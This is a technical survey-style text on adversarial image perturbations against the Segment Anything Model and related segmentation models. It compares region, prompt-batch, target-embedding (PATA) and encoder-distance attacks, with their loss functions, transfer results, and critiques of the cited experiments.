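| EfficientSAM (Ti) | 8% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| EfficientSAM (S) | 12% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| HQ-SAM (L) | 69% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| FastSAM (S) | 40% | 35% | 26% | 21% |
| HQ-SAM (H) | 71% | 42% | 30% | 37% |
| FastSAM (X) | 68% | 60% | 55% | 38% |
| MobileSAM | 73% | 53% | 57% | 58% |

The attack transfers best to models that resemble the surrogate. HQ-SAM (B) loses its masks almost completely, and Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern across the HQ-SAM models to their similarity to the original SAM. MobileSAM keeps more than half of its overlap at every budget.

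At small budgets, the attack appears most successful on EfficientSAM, but increasing the budget eightfold barely changes the figures for that model. Either the faintest perturbation already destroys nearly every mask, or something other than the attack keeps the overlap low. Testing random noise of the same strength would distinguish the two cases, but Shen and colleagues report no such control.

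Finally, they uploaded a few hand-picked images, perturbed with a budget of 8/255, to Meta's public SAM demo and judged the masks by eye. Some clicks in the rectangle failed to return a usable mask, as intended, but others still returned one. They suspect that the demo processes images before segmenting them or has some other countermeasure. The test shows that a perturbation from a local ViT-B can still work after being uploaded to a real service, but it gives no success rate.

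Newer models have been harder to fool. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran S-RA and four other attacks at 10/255. The attacks fooled SAM but largely failed on SAM 2. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* tested SAM 3 with three earlier attacks, including S-RA.

### Leaving the rest of the picture intact

A region attack can hide one object while the rest of the image still segments normally. In an example from Shen and colleagues, clicks anywhere in a box around a corgi no longer separate the dog from its surroundings, but clicks elsewhere in the photograph return ordinary masks. A user would soon suspect a damaged file or a broken program if every click failed, but might not if only the dog were missed. This matters even more in an automated system, where a missing traffic sign among correctly outlined cars may trigger no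 alarm.

This local control is an advantage of prompt-based attacks. Their loss includes only the clicks the attacker selects, so spoiling other masks does not improve it. When an attack instead maximises the embedding divergence over the whole grid, damage anywhere in the image counts towards the objective. The attacker could restrict the divergence to the cells over the object, but would still have less direct control over which masks fail, because each cell also carries information from elsewhere in the image.

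However, S-RA's loss does not protect the other masks. The perturbation can change every pixel in the image, including those outside the rectangle, and the encoder passes information between distant patches. The one-click attack by Zhang and colleagues also damaged masks at clicks it did not target. The only evidence that segmentation stays normal outside the rectangle is one example image, with no mIoU for clicks there.

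An attacker could enforce local control by adding a second term to the loss:

L = average of L(x + δ, p) over clicks inside R + β · average of ‖f(x + δ, q) − f(x, q)‖² over clicks q outside R

In this formula, f stands for SAM's scores. The second term grows as the scores for an outside click move away from their original values, and β sets the weight of this term. Shen and colleagues tried neither this penalty nor the simpler option of restricting the perturbation to pixels inside the rectangle, which leaves fewer pixels to work with.

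### A map of wrong regions

By contrast, the attack in *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024) covers the whole image. It tries to make SAM draw boundaries in the wrong places by splitting large regions and enlarging small ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's prompt.

The attack first runs SAM on the clean image to collect its masks. It then creates a region-guided map, a new picture in which the regions have the wrong sizes. The attack takes a tenth of the image's shorter side as a length, and a region counts as small if its area is no more than that length squared. In an image of 1000 × 1000 pixels, the length is 100, so regions of up to 10,000 pixels are small. A car of 300 × 300 pixels is large, and the attack cuts it into blocks of 100 × 100, each with its own random colour. A button of 20 × 20 pixels is small, and the attack expands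 it in 100 rounds. If each round adds one pixel on every side, the button grows to 220 × 220 pixels, more than a hundred times its original area. The attack also gives the expanded button a random colour, except on pixels already assigned to another region.

The finished map goes through SAM's image encoder like any photograph. With φ for the embedding and c for the map, the attack minimises

L = cos( φ(x + δ), φ(x) ) − λ · cos( φ(x + δ), φ(c) )

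where cos measures how similar two embeddings are and λ is 1 by default. The perturbed image thus moves away from the original and towards the map. The mask decoder takes no part in the optimisation, which makes this an encoder attack despite its use of masks to draw the map. During the optimisation, the attack also shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random, averages gradients over several scales and carries over part of each earlier gradient, a technique known as momentum.

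Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 SA-1B images with 98,875 masks, using a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps on ViT-B. The mIoU with the ground-truth masks was 26.64% on ViT-B itself, 28.63% on ViT-L and 30.98% on ViT-H. With UAD, an encoder attack and the strongest alternative, it was 51.53%, 66.07% and 68.96%. The attack therefore weakens only slightly when it is transferred to another encoder.

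They also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. The last column gives the share of masks on ViT-B whose overlap fell to 10% or less, so higher values mean a stronger attack.

| Version of the attack | mIoU, ViT-B | mIoU, ViT-L | mIoU, ViT-H | Masks nearly destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither map nor other additions | 49.98% | 71.49% | 75.24% | 23.66% |
| Map only | 45.71% | 70.66% | 74.54% | 32.83% |
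| Momentum and altered copies, no map | 30.27% | 32.02% | 33.22% | 40.39% |
| All parts | 26.87% | 28.27% | 31.15% | 55.60% |

The altered copies account for most of the attack's strength and nearly all of its transfer, although the attack is named after the map. Without the map, it still beats UAD by a wide margin. The map's clearest effect is to raise the share of masks that SAM loses almost entirely. It is also a better target than an arbitrary picture. When Liu and colleagues steered the perturbation towards other photographs instead, the attack was less effective, with mIoU about three points higher on ViT-B and six points higher on ViT-H.

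Two of the comparisons are hard to interpret. Attack-SAM with many clicks left an mIoU of 68.07% on ViT-B, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 9.71% with 400 clicks. The two groups compared SAM's masks with different references, but that alone hardly explains such a large gap. On FastSAM, the region-guided attack left an mIoU of only 5.32%, but even Attack-SAM, which barely affected ViT-H, left only 38.13%. FastSAM's masks may match the ground truth poorly before any attack, but Liu and colleagues don't give its score on clean images.

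They lowered the budget to 4/255 for Meta's online demo and showed examples in which the attack disrupted masks for clicks, boxes and the segment-everything mode. They also acknowledge that the map can't represent overlapping regions, since each pixel has only one colour. SAM's masks often overlap, such as those for a shirt and the person wearing it.

### A different batch of clicks at each step

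Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) returned to losses on guessed clicks in *Segment Shards*. Attack-SAM's joint loss includes every guessed click at every step, whereas their prompt batch attack divides an 8 × 8 grid of clicks into four batches of 16 and switches to the next batch after each update. Because the attack uses momentum, the direction of each update reflects several batches.

The goal also differs from mask removal, because the loss is the squared distance between SAM's output for the attacked image and its output for an arbitrary other photograph. In the example images, SAM breaks the scene into small fragments that match no object, the result that gives the paper its title.

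They compared four attacks on 300 street scenes and tested them on the attacker's own grid and on two denser ones. The table gives the mIoU, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | 8 × 8 clicks (used in the attack) | 16 × 16 clicks | 20 × 20 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clicks, embedding only | 69.4% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| All 64 clicks at every step | 51.5% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| One batch after another | 57.7% | 60.3% | 60.0% |
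| Batches in rotation | 34.2% | 47.4% | 46.4% |

The third row is the fairest control. That attack uses the same batches and number of updates as the rotating version, but it finishes each batch before starting the next. Rotation lowers the mIoU by more than 12 points on the denser grids, so the order of the clicks matters. Huang, Fan and colleagues found the same ranking on the denser grids for 200 pictures of crowds. Rotation also did best by a wide margin on 200 pictures of food.

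The attack without clicks performs almost equally on all three grids, as expected, since it doesn't depend on any of them. It is also the weakest of the four. The comparison covers only one encoder attack, whose loss pulls the embedding towards one other photograph, so it doesn't show that encoder attacks are weaker in general.

The score captures fragmented masks better than missing ones. Huang, Fan and colleagues match each mask on the attacked image to the most similar mask on the clean image, then average the overlaps. If an attack deleted nine of ten masks and left the tenth untouched, the score would be 100% and the attack would appear to have failed. We can therefore infer little from the result about an attack such as S-RA, which aims for empty masks. The team also tested random noise as a control, which left the score at 82.3% on the street scenes. This confirms that most of the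 damage comes from the optimisation.

The default budget also makes comparison difficult. At 0.2 of the full range, or 51/255, it is more than six times the usual 8/255. In a separate experiment on the street scenes, the rotating attack left 17.6% at this budget and the attack on all clicks together left 24.1%. At 0.05, about 13/255, the figures were 58.5% and 61.4%, so the rotating attack's advantage shrank from 6.5 points to 2.9. Huang, Fan and colleagues did not test a budget as small as 8/255.

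*Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything Model* (2024) introduced Omni-Attack-SAM, another attack for unseen prompts. It needs no ground-truth masks and reportedly lowers the mIoU by over 35% compared with earlier attacks on SA-1B and Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset of everyday photographs. The attacker can also add any available information about the prompt. *Robust SAM* later addressed transfer between types of prompt, such as from clicks to boxes.

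## Copying another image's embedding (PATA)

Zheng and colleagues set a harder goal than hiding an object from every click, which only requires lowering SAM's scores. Their attacker chooses a target image and alters another photograph so that SAM returns the target's masks for it. If the altered photograph shows a dog and the target shows a cow, a click on the dog picture should return the mask that a click at the same position returns on the cow picture. Zhang and colleagues had already made SAM return a mask from another photograph, but only for a click they knew in advance. Zheng and colleagues wanted the attack to work for any prompt. They released a preprint in 2023 and published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia* in 2025.

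### Optimising for many clicks

They first tried to extend Attack-SAM's targeted loss to many clicks. For each click k, the loss sets a desired score tᵢ(k) at every pixel i. The desired score is 40 if the pixel belongs to the target image's mask for that click and −10 if it doesn't. With yᵢ(k) for SAM's actual score on the altered image, the attacker minimises

L = Σ (yᵢ(k) − tᵢ(k))², summed over all pixels i and all training clicks k

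Zheng and colleagues ran this attack on 100 random images from SA-1B, with full access to ViT-B, a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They trained the attack on between 1 and 100 random clicks and tested it on 64 others. They measured the mIoU with the target masks, where a higher value means a more successful attack. With 100 training clicks, it was 57.57% on the training clicks and 47.03% on the unseen ones.

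Adding training clicks raised the score on unseen clicks but lowered it on the training clicks. Both effects follow from PGD lowering the total loss across the training clicks. Suppose raising one colour value by one level lowers the loss for click A by 6 and raises the losses for clicks B and C by 2 each. The total falls by 2, so PGD raises the value, which improves the mask at A and worsens the masks at B and C. An attack on B alone would have lowered the same value. With more training clicks, each click's mask depends more often on changes that were made because they lower the loss for other clicks, so the average training score drops. The changes that remain help many clicks at once, so they are also more likely to help an unseen click.

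The conflict is sharper than in mask removal, where the attacker wants lower scores for every click. Here, a pixel on the cow should score 40 when the user clicks on the cow and −10 when the user clicks on the grass. These targets are compatible in principle, since the cow picture's own embedding produces both masks. But the attacker can change each colour value by only eight levels and usually can't reproduce that embedding exactly, so improving the mask for one click may make the mask for another less accurate.

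Zheng and colleagues argue that with infinitely many training clicks, the attack would score the same on training and unseen clicks, and that this score is the best it could reach on unseen ones. If the training score keeps falling as clicks are added, that limit is below 57.57%, so more clicks alone would not make the attack work well on unseen clicks.

In *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, which introduced UAD, Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) also report that perturbations can overfit to one type of prompt. In their examples, a perturbation optimised on a text prompt had little effect when the prompt was a box, and perturbations optimised on clicks or boxes barely affected the masks for text prompts. They used these examples to argue for attacking the image encoder instead.

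### Dropping the mask decoder

Zheng and colleagues did the same with their prompt-agnostic target attack (PATA). With x for the original image, z for the target image and φ for the embedding, PATA minimises

L = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖², with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker computes φ(z) once and then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of x to bring its embedding closer. (The published formula lists a prompt among the inputs to the embedding, but SAM's encoder never receives one.)

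The clean image's embedding, φ(x), doesn't appear in this loss. PATA moves the perturbed image's embedding towards a chosen target, whereas Croce and Hein's attack maximises its distance from the clean embedding. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, with the clean image at (4, 0) and the target at (0, 3), a perturbed embedding at (9, 0) would be 5 units from the clean one, but its distance from the target would have grown from 5 units to about 9.5. This change would improve the objective of Croce and Hein's attack but increase PATA's loss.

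PATA reached an mIoU of 75.71% with the target masks, compared with 47.03% for the prompt-based attack on unseen clicks. The prompt-based attack reached only 57.57% on its own training clicks, so better generalisation to new clicks can't account for all of PATA's improvement.

Zheng and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring the distance between the embeddings. Mean squared error (MSE) gave 75.71%. Huber loss, which squares small differences but grows only linearly for large ones, gave 75.48%. Cosine loss, which compares the directions of the two embeddings and ignores their lengths, gave 74.52%. The three results span 1.19 points on 100 images, too little to establish that one loss is better. A near-tie between MSE and cosine loss is what one would expect if SAM's embeddings have similar lengths, because

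‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 · ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ · cos(a, b)

With the lengths fixed, the squared distance depends only on the cosine, and lowering one means raising the other.

The idea of copying an embedding is older than SAM. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) cites earlier work that altered one image until its embedding closely resembled that of a very different guide image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the Activation Attack of 2019, which alters an image to bring its activations at one layer of a classifier closer to those of an image from another class. PATA applies much the same loss to SAM's encoder. This loss suits SAM particularly well because the embedding is the decoder's only source of information about the image.

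### Matching masks and matching embeddings

Zheng and colleagues claim that the prompt-based loss and PATA's loss have the same objective. In their view, the many clicks collectively push the embedding towards that of the target image, and PATA pushes it there directly. The claim is right in one direction, because if the two embeddings were identical, SAM would return the same masks for both images given any click, box or rough mask.

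Copying the embedding is enough to copy the masks, but it may not be necessary. A mask depends only on which scores exceed zero, so two different embeddings can yield the same masks. Some of the 64 × 64 × 256 numbers in the embedding may also have little or no effect on the decoder's output.

The losses also differ once the attack has matched the target embedding. Suppose SAM gives a pixel on the cow a score of 12 in the unaltered cow picture. A perfect copy of the embedding reproduces that score and brings PATA's loss to zero. The prompt-based loss has a target score of 40, so it still assigns the pixel an error of (12 − 40)² = 784 and keeps pushing the score up, even though the pixel is already in the right mask.

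In practice neither loss reaches zero, so the attacks produce different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation leaves an error of 3 in a number that the decoder ignores, and another leaves an error of 2 in a number that determines the edge of the mask. PATA's loss is 9 for the first and 4 for the second, so PATA selects the second. A loss computed on masks would favour the first, because it gives a better mask.

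The prompt-based attack did 18 points worse on its training clicks, although by this reasoning it should have done better. Its gradient may be harder to follow through the decoder, or requiring scores of 40 may divert the optimisation from pixels near the mask's edge. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. Zheng and colleagues could have tested the second by using the target image's actual scores in place of 40 and −10.

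They support their approach with an analogy to MobileSAM, whose developers trained a lightweight encoder to reproduce the embeddings of SAM's large encoder and left the mask decoder unchanged. The old decoder worked surprisingly well with the new encoder, so an approximate copy of an embedding can be good enough. But a PATA attacker's copy may be much rougher, because the attacker can change only the image's pixels, within the budget, while MobileSAM's developers could change all of their encoder's weights.

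### Feature dominance

All the PATA results so far come from the encoder used to optimise the attack. To attack an encoder with unknown weights, Zheng and colleagues optimise the image on ViT-B and hope that it has a similar embedding in ViT-L and ViT-H. They suspected that the target's features in the altered image were too weak to transfer reliably, and looked for a way to measure how weak they were.

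They adapted a test from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020). The test adds two images together, runs the sum through a classifier and checks which image's class scores correlate more strongly with those of the sum. In one example, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.19, and the classifier labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the same label it gave the first image alone. For 445 of 1,000 random pairs, the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two images, and that image had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases.

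For SAM, Zheng and colleagues replaced the class scores with embeddings and the correlation with cosine similarity. They add the adversarial image to an ordinary photograph, the competition image, and define feature dominance as

fd = cos(f_adv, f_mix) − cos(f_com, f_mix)

where f_adv, f_com and f_mix are the embeddings of the adversarial image, the competition image and their sum. If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.5, the dominance is 0.2, and the adversarial image contributes more to the mixture. A negative value means that the competition image contributes more. Averaging over several competition images reduces the effect of chance.

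Before the attack, the image is an ordinary photograph, so its average dominance should be about zero. The dominance falls as PATA brings the image's embedding closer to the target. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the copied features are fragile and therefore transfer poorly. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for a single image behaves like noise by itself and forms meaningful features only in combination with that image. This may explain the fragility, because adding a second photograph could disrupt the combination.

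The link between dominance and transfer is less well established than the fall in dominance. Overlaying a photograph changes the input, while switching encoders changes the weights, so an image could withstand one but not the other. Zheng and colleagues tested the link indirectly by raising dominance and checking whether transfer improved.

### PATA+ and PATA++

PATA+ adds a second term, the regulariser, to the loss:

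L = L(MSE) + λ · L(reg)

The first term moves the embedding towards the target. The second term, weighted by λ, must fall when the dominance rises, as −fd does. The attacker thus looks for a perturbation that resembles the target and still influences the mixture when another image is added.

PATA+ compares the adversarial image with several competition images at every step. This multiplies the computation and requires a supply of other photographs. PATA++ avoids both costs as follows:

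1. Crop a random patch from the clean version of the image under attack and use it as the only competition image.
2. Add the patch to the current adversarial image.
3. Compute the feature dominance from the embeddings of the adversarial image, the patch and their sum.
4. Combine the regulariser with the distance to the target embedding, and take one PGD step.
5. Return to step 1 with a new patch.

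Over many steps, the attack uses many competitors without evaluating them all at once. It still takes more computation than plain PATA, because each step must embed the patch and the mixture as well as the adversarial image.

Zheng and colleagues also combined PATA with two established techniques for improving transfer, momentum and translation-invariant smoothing (TI). TI blends the gradient at each pixel with those of its neighbours, which makes the perturbation less dependent on exact positions. The table gives the mIoU with the target masks for perturbations optimised on ViT-B at 8/255. Higher values mean a stronger attack.

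| Attack | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| PATA with momentum | 22.77% | 20.97% |
| PATA | 26.36% | 22.78% |
| PATA with TI | 27.10% | 25.18% |
| PATA+ | 29.46% | 25.91% |
| PATA++ with momentum | 30.51% | 26.18% |
| PATA++ | 30.92% | 26.58% |
| PATA++ with TI | 33.53% | 30.16% |

The regulariser in PATA++ adds 4.56 points on ViT-L and 3.80 on ViT-H, and smoothing adds a few more points. PATA++ does slightly better than PATA+ even though it uses fewer competitors per step. Because PATA++ changes both the kind of competition image and how the attack uses it, the comparison doesn't identify the cause of the improvement. Momentum, which often helps attacks on classifiers, makes PATA worse. Zheng and colleagues found that momentum also lowers feature dominance. This fits their explanation, but they call the investigation preliminary.

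The attack's success depends on the regulariser's weight, λ. On ViT-L, the mIoU rises from 26.36% without the regulariser to 28.94% at λ = 0.001 and 30.92% at λ = 0.01, then falls to 14.24% at λ = 0.1, where the regulariser probably outweighs the pull towards the target. Zheng and colleagues used 0.01, which gave the best black-box results of the tested values on both encoders. A real attacker couldn't tune λ on a model they had no access to, but that matters little here, because tuning on either encoder would have led to the same choice.

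They left out a third technique, randomly resizing the image during the optimisation. Resizing changes the dimensions of the embedding, so it no longer lines up with the target's. Liu and colleagues later added random shifts, rotations and changes of scale to a version of their region-guided attack that already used momentum. This lowered the mIoU with the ground-truth masks on ViT-L from 69.98% to 33.38%, a much larger gain in transfer than any in the table above. But their attack was meant to spoil masks, and random shifts could interfere with a targeted attack, which has to put the new mask in a particular place.

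### How much of the target mask survives transfer

In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen and colleagues say that the targeted attack by Zheng and colleagues transfers to some extent but is much weaker when it does. Plain PATA's score falls by about two thirds, from 75.71% on ViT-B to 26.36% on ViT-L and 22.78% on ViT-H. Even PATA++ with smoothing stays below half of the white-box figure.

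These percentages probably understate the loss, because two unrelated masks can overlap by chance. Zheng and colleagues don't report the overlap between the target masks and SAM's masks on the unaltered images, but their tests with other budgets allow a rough estimate.

| Budget | PATA++ on ViT-L | PATA++ on ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 22.03% | 20.07% |
| 8/255 | 30.92% | 26.58% |
| 12/255 | 38.14% | 31.57% |
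| 16/255 | 41.73% | 35.17% |

Extrapolating linearly from the first two rows to a budget of zero gives an overlap of about 13% on both encoders. The run with λ = 0.1, in which the attack mostly failed, ended near the same level, at 14.24% and 13.33%. The true starting point may be lower, because gains diminish as the budget grows and the curve may be steeper near zero. If it is 13%, PATA raises the overlap by about 63 points on ViT-B but by only 13 on ViT-L and 10 on ViT-H, between a sixth and a fifth as much. From the same starting point, PATA++ with smoothing raises it by about 21 points on ViT-L and 17 on ViT-H.

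A larger budget helps but doesn't close the gap. At 16/255, PATA++ still scores far lower on both unseen encoders than plain PATA does on ViT-B at 8/255.

Shen and colleagues' own basic attack, S-RA, also weakens when it moves from ViT-B to ViT-H, but at 8/255 it keeps more of its effect than PATA does, and T-RA keeps most of its effect. This is partly because many different errors in the new encoder can hide an object, whereas PATA needs one particular error. Zheng and colleagues show individual images in which PATA++ produces recognisable target masks on the larger encoders, for clicks, boxes and the segment-everything mode, but the averages suggest that such clear results are not typical.

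### An outside test of the regulariser

A transferred perturbation that fails to produce the target mask may still ruin the original one. Lu and colleagues measured this damage by optimising perturbations on ViT-B and comparing SAM's masks with the annotations, so lower values mean a stronger attack. They used the same budget and the same numbers of images, masks and steps as Liu and colleagues. They call plain target matching "AA", after the Activation Attack, and use "PATA" for the version with a regulariser. The table uses Zheng and colleagues' names instead.

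| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATA | 61.06% | 70.70% | 72.87% | 32.64% |
| PATA+ | 61.36% | 70.81% | 73.07% | 32.74% |
| PATA++ | 61.54% | 71.02% | 73.16% | 32.85% |

The regulariser doesn't improve results on any of the four models. The differences are at most half a point, too small to show that it does harm. Liu and colleagues give identical figures for these attacks, so their table isn't a second test.

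This result doesn't refute Zheng and colleagues, because they measured resemblance to the target, and a mask could move closer to the cow's outline without moving further from the dog's. Lu and colleagues also describe PATA++ as drawing a new competition image at each step and don't mention patches from the attacked image, so their version may differ from the original. Still, if higher dominance made adversarial features more robust in general, the regulariser should add at least some damage on the larger encoders. The evidence for the regulariser is a gain of about four points in one group's experiments on 100 images.

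The white-box results are harder to reconcile. According to Zheng and colleagues, PATA replaces most of SAM's masks on ViT-B with close copies of the target's. In Lu and colleagues' test, SAM's masks on the same encoder still overlap the original annotations by 61%, and only 13% of them have an overlap of 10% or less. Boxes may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues sampled five clicks and three boxes per object, and a box drawn around the dog keeps the mask in roughly the right area even when the embedding describes a cow. But if all eight prompts count equally, then even with perfect masks from the boxes, the masks from clicks would have to overlap the annotations by about 38% on average to produce the reported 61%. The choice of target images, the size of the objects or the implementation must account for the rest. Measuring both overlaps on the same attacked images, with clicks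 and boxes reported separately, would show how completely PATA replaces one set of masks with the other.

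## Pushing the embedding away from the clean image (Segment (Almost) Nothing)

PATA pulls an image's embedding towards that of a second photograph. Croce and Hein use no second photograph and instead push the embedding as far as possible from that of the clean image, in whichever direction the optimisation finds. They wanted to avoid two weaknesses of prompt-based attacks: the attacker has to rerun them for every new prompt, and a user may escape them by prompting differently. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in 2024.

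A prompt-based attack computes its loss on masks for a chosen prompt. The encoder attack computes it on the embedding and, with no colour value moving by more than ε, maximises

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²

If a user clicks on ten objects in a photograph, attacking each prompt separately would produce ten different files, but the user opens only one. The encoder attack produces a single file for all ten clicks and any box the user might draw afterwards.

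Earlier attacks on ordinary segmentation models also distorted internal features. One that Croce and Hein describe pulls the features towards a random vector and adds a loss on the model's final predictions. Their own attack uses neither a target vector nor the predictions.

### A zero gradient at the clean image

The encoder attack can't start from the clean image, because the gradient there is zero. The gradient of the squared distance is

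∇L = 2 · Jᵀ · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x))

where J holds the derivative of every number in the embedding with respect to every colour value. Before the attack changes anything, δ is zero and the two embeddings are identical, so the bracket is zero and so is the whole gradient. PGD moves each colour value by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. The attack would therefore remain at the clean image however many steps it took.

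An encoder with one input and one output illustrates the problem. If the output is three times the input, changing the input by δ changes the output by 3δ. The loss is the square of that change, 9δ², and its gradient is 18δ. At the clean image, δ = 0, the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the attack cannot start there, but any small displacement is enough to start it. At δ = 0.5 the gradient is 9, so the attack raises the colour value further. At δ = −0.5 the gradient is −9, so the attack lowers the value further.

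The attacker therefore adds a random perturbation first. Croce and Hein note in their earlier work on classifiers that PGD usually starts either at the original image or at a random point within the budget, but only the random point works for this loss. FGSM from the clean image would also fail, because its single step would have length zero.

The random start also affects which perturbation the attack finds. Close to the clean image, a perturbation and its opposite move the embedding by almost the same distance, as +0.5 and −0.5 do in the example, so their losses are nearly equal. Two runs on the same photograph may therefore end with different perturbations and damage different masks. Croce and Hein don't discuss the starting point or report how much the results vary between starts.

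ClipMSE and PATA avoid the problem because neither compares the image with its clean version, so both normally start with a nonzero gradient.

### How APGD sets its step size

With PGD, the attacker must choose a step size in advance. Large steps explore the permitted changes quickly but can overshoot, while small steps make steady progress but may get stuck at a poor solution nearby. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the attacker sets only the number of steps.

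The first step has a length of 2ε, which is 16 colour levels for a budget of 8/255. That is enough to move a value from one edge of the budget to the other, so after the first step every colour value with a non-zero gradient is at an edge of its permitted range, unless it reaches 0 or 255 first.

From the second step on, APGD also uses momentum. It first computes the point z that ordinary PGD would reach, and then combines that move with the previous one:

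xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

For example, a colour value might be 120 in the clean image, 118 one step ago and 122 now. If the gradient is positive, a step of 16 levels would take it to 138, and the projection brings it back to 128, so the PGD move is +6. The previous move was +4. APGD moves the value by 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5 levels, to 127.5.

The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

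- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the previous checkpoint, and APGD did not shorten the steps there.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best perturbation found so far. The step size stays at 2ε at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the 22 steps before it increased the loss. Later checkpoints are closer together, so the search becomes more local towards the end.

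On classifiers, APGD's gain over PGD was consistent but modest. Croce and Hein tested 43 models with the standard classification loss, and APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of them. On average, the models classified 54.00% of images correctly under APGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. They didn't run the same comparison with the embedding loss on SAM, so the strength of their attack can't be credited to APGD in particular.

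Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the encoder, so a complete attack on one image takes about 100 of each.

### One click per object

Croce and Hein attacked SAM's largest encoder, ViT-H, and measured the damage on 100 validation images from ADE20K at 512 × 512 pixels. For each class in an image, such as "car" or "wall", they selected the largest connected region and discarded it if it covered fewer than 900 pixels. They placed one click in each remaining region, at the point farthest from its border. This gave 589 mask-click pairs. They compared the annotated mask with the one SAM ranked highest of its three, so lower agreement means a stronger attack.

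| Budget | mIoU with the annotation | Share of the clean score lost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.86% | – |
| 1/255 | 16.71% | 72% |
| 2/255 | 11.63% | 81% |
| 4/255 | 9.42% | 84% |
| 8/255 | 7.33% | 88% |

With a budget of 1/255, a colour value of 120 can change only to 119 or 121, yet SAM's mIoU falls by nearly three quarters. Raising the budget to 8/255 lowers it by only another nine points. The clicks also favoured SAM because they were deep inside regions, where a point is less ambiguous than near the edge.

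The remaining 7.33% is an average overlap, so it doesn't show what the masks looked like. Some of the loss may come from how SAM ranks its three candidate masks. A perturbation can leave a good mask among them but raise the quality score of a worse one, and this test would count that as a full failure. Huang and colleagues avoided this effect by keeping the candidate that best matched the annotation.

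Rounding could matter at the smallest budget, which is one level. APGD can leave a colour value between two whole levels, like the 127.5 above, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so a change of half a level becomes either nothing or the full budget. Rounding matters less at 4/255 or 8/255, because it alters a smaller share of each change. Croce and Hein don't mention rounding the images before testing them.

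### Several clicks, boxes and the whole image

A user who gets a bad mask normally adds more clicks. To imitate this, Croce and Hein used images from SA-1B and sampled random points inside an annotated object as foreground clicks and outside it as background clicks. They tried one foreground click, three foreground clicks, two of each kind and four of each kind, and repeated each test with a second random selection.

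On the clean images, SAM segmented the object precisely with every combination. On the attacked images, even eight clicks generally failed to recover the mask, particularly at 8/255, because extra clicks resolve ambiguity without repairing the damaged embedding.

Box prompts failed in several ways. Some masks were almost empty. Others lay inside the box but covered the object's surroundings instead of the object. A few extended beyond the box. The failures were worst for small and medium-sized objects.

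The attack was less effective when the box enclosed the entire image. With such a box, SAM returned the background on the clean image, and the attack could not completely erase that mask. Croce and Hein don't explain why, but the box itself may largely determine the mask, since almost every location inside it could belong to a background that fills most of the frame.

Masks of large plain areas were also harder to remove in the segment-everything mode. At a budget of 1/255, the attack already changed most of the output substantially and left wide parts of many images without masks, but some of the largest areas of uniform colour lost their correct masks only at larger budgets.

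Apart from the single-click test, all of this evidence is example images. Croce and Hein give no mIoU for boxes or several clicks, so their results don't show whether a box protects the user better than a click does.

### Text prompts on SEEM

The released version of SAM did not accept text prompts, so Croce and Hein used SEEM, a promptable segmentation model from other researchers. A SEEM user can enter the name of a class, and the model can also label every region of an image, by default with 133 classes of everyday objects and surfaces. Like SAM's, its image encoder receives only the image. Croce and Hein attacked two encoders, the small Focal-T and the larger Focal-L, each with 100 steps of APGD.

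With Focal-L and a budget of 1/255, a single perturbed image noticeably degraded the masks for all the class names, for both large and small objects. The same budget also changed the predicted classes in the labelled maps. Some shapes remained recognisable at small budgets but disappeared at larger ones. The smaller encoder gave similar results. These tests, too, were judged from example images rather than by a score.

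These tests used short class names and gave the attacker full access to the encoder. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* argues that attacks on features struggle with the open-ended phrases that SAM 3 accepts, because the wording can be ambiguous and the attack has to disrupt every object that might match it. The paper lists Croce and Hein's method among the encoder-only attacks but doesn't include it in the preliminary test on SAM 3 that motivates this argument.

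### Distance is not damage

The attack maximises a distance between embeddings, but the attacker wants to damage masks, and a larger distance does not always do more damage. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the clean image's embedding is (2, 0) and the decoder uses only the first number. It returns the object's mask if that number is above zero and an empty mask otherwise.

| Shift | New embedding | Squared distance | Mask |
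|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0 | Present |
| (0, 5) | (2, 5) | 25 | Present |
| (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | 9 | Empty |

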